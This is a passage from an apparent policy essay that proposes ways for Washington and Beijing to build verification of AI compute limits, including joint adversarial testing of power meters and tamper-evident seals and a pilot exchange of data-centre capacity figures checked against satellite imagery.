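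They could also test devices. Each side could bring a power meter, a network monitor or a tamper-evident seal, and let the other try to fool it. This would be more informative than testing at home, because the attackers would be the inspectors' real opponents. It would also cost far less than discovering a flaw after installing millions of devices. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. Two years later, a 1974 treaty between the two governments limiting the size of such tests entered into force with new verification rules.

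A pilot data exchange could start with data centres above 10 megawatts. Each government would confidentially list a few sites and their electrical capacity, and the other would compare the list with its own satellite images. The sites are visible anyway, so neither side would reveal much. Any disagreement would show where their definitions or measurement methods differed. Doing this early would help, because neither government would yet know whether it would gain by overstating or understating its stock of computing power.

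*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that methods for enforcing export controls could later support international agreements on AI. But Beijing would have good reason to distrust a device first used to deny it chips. A joint test would give Chinese engineers a chance to reject or change the design.

The British pilot tested one relevant technology with government backing, but it involved private organisations and did not measure anyone's computing power. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have produced a brief on how outsiders could confirm claims about advanced AI systems, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Washington and Beijing have not announced any joint tests of devices or any exchange of figures on chips or data centres, though they could be doing some of this privately.

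The exchange on testing models that Bessent proposed in November 2026 would come closest to preparing for checks on a compute limit, especially if the two governments sent engineers who could later work on meters and seals. But a joint test would require the United States to relax the ban on technical collaboration that it announced before the Geneva talks.
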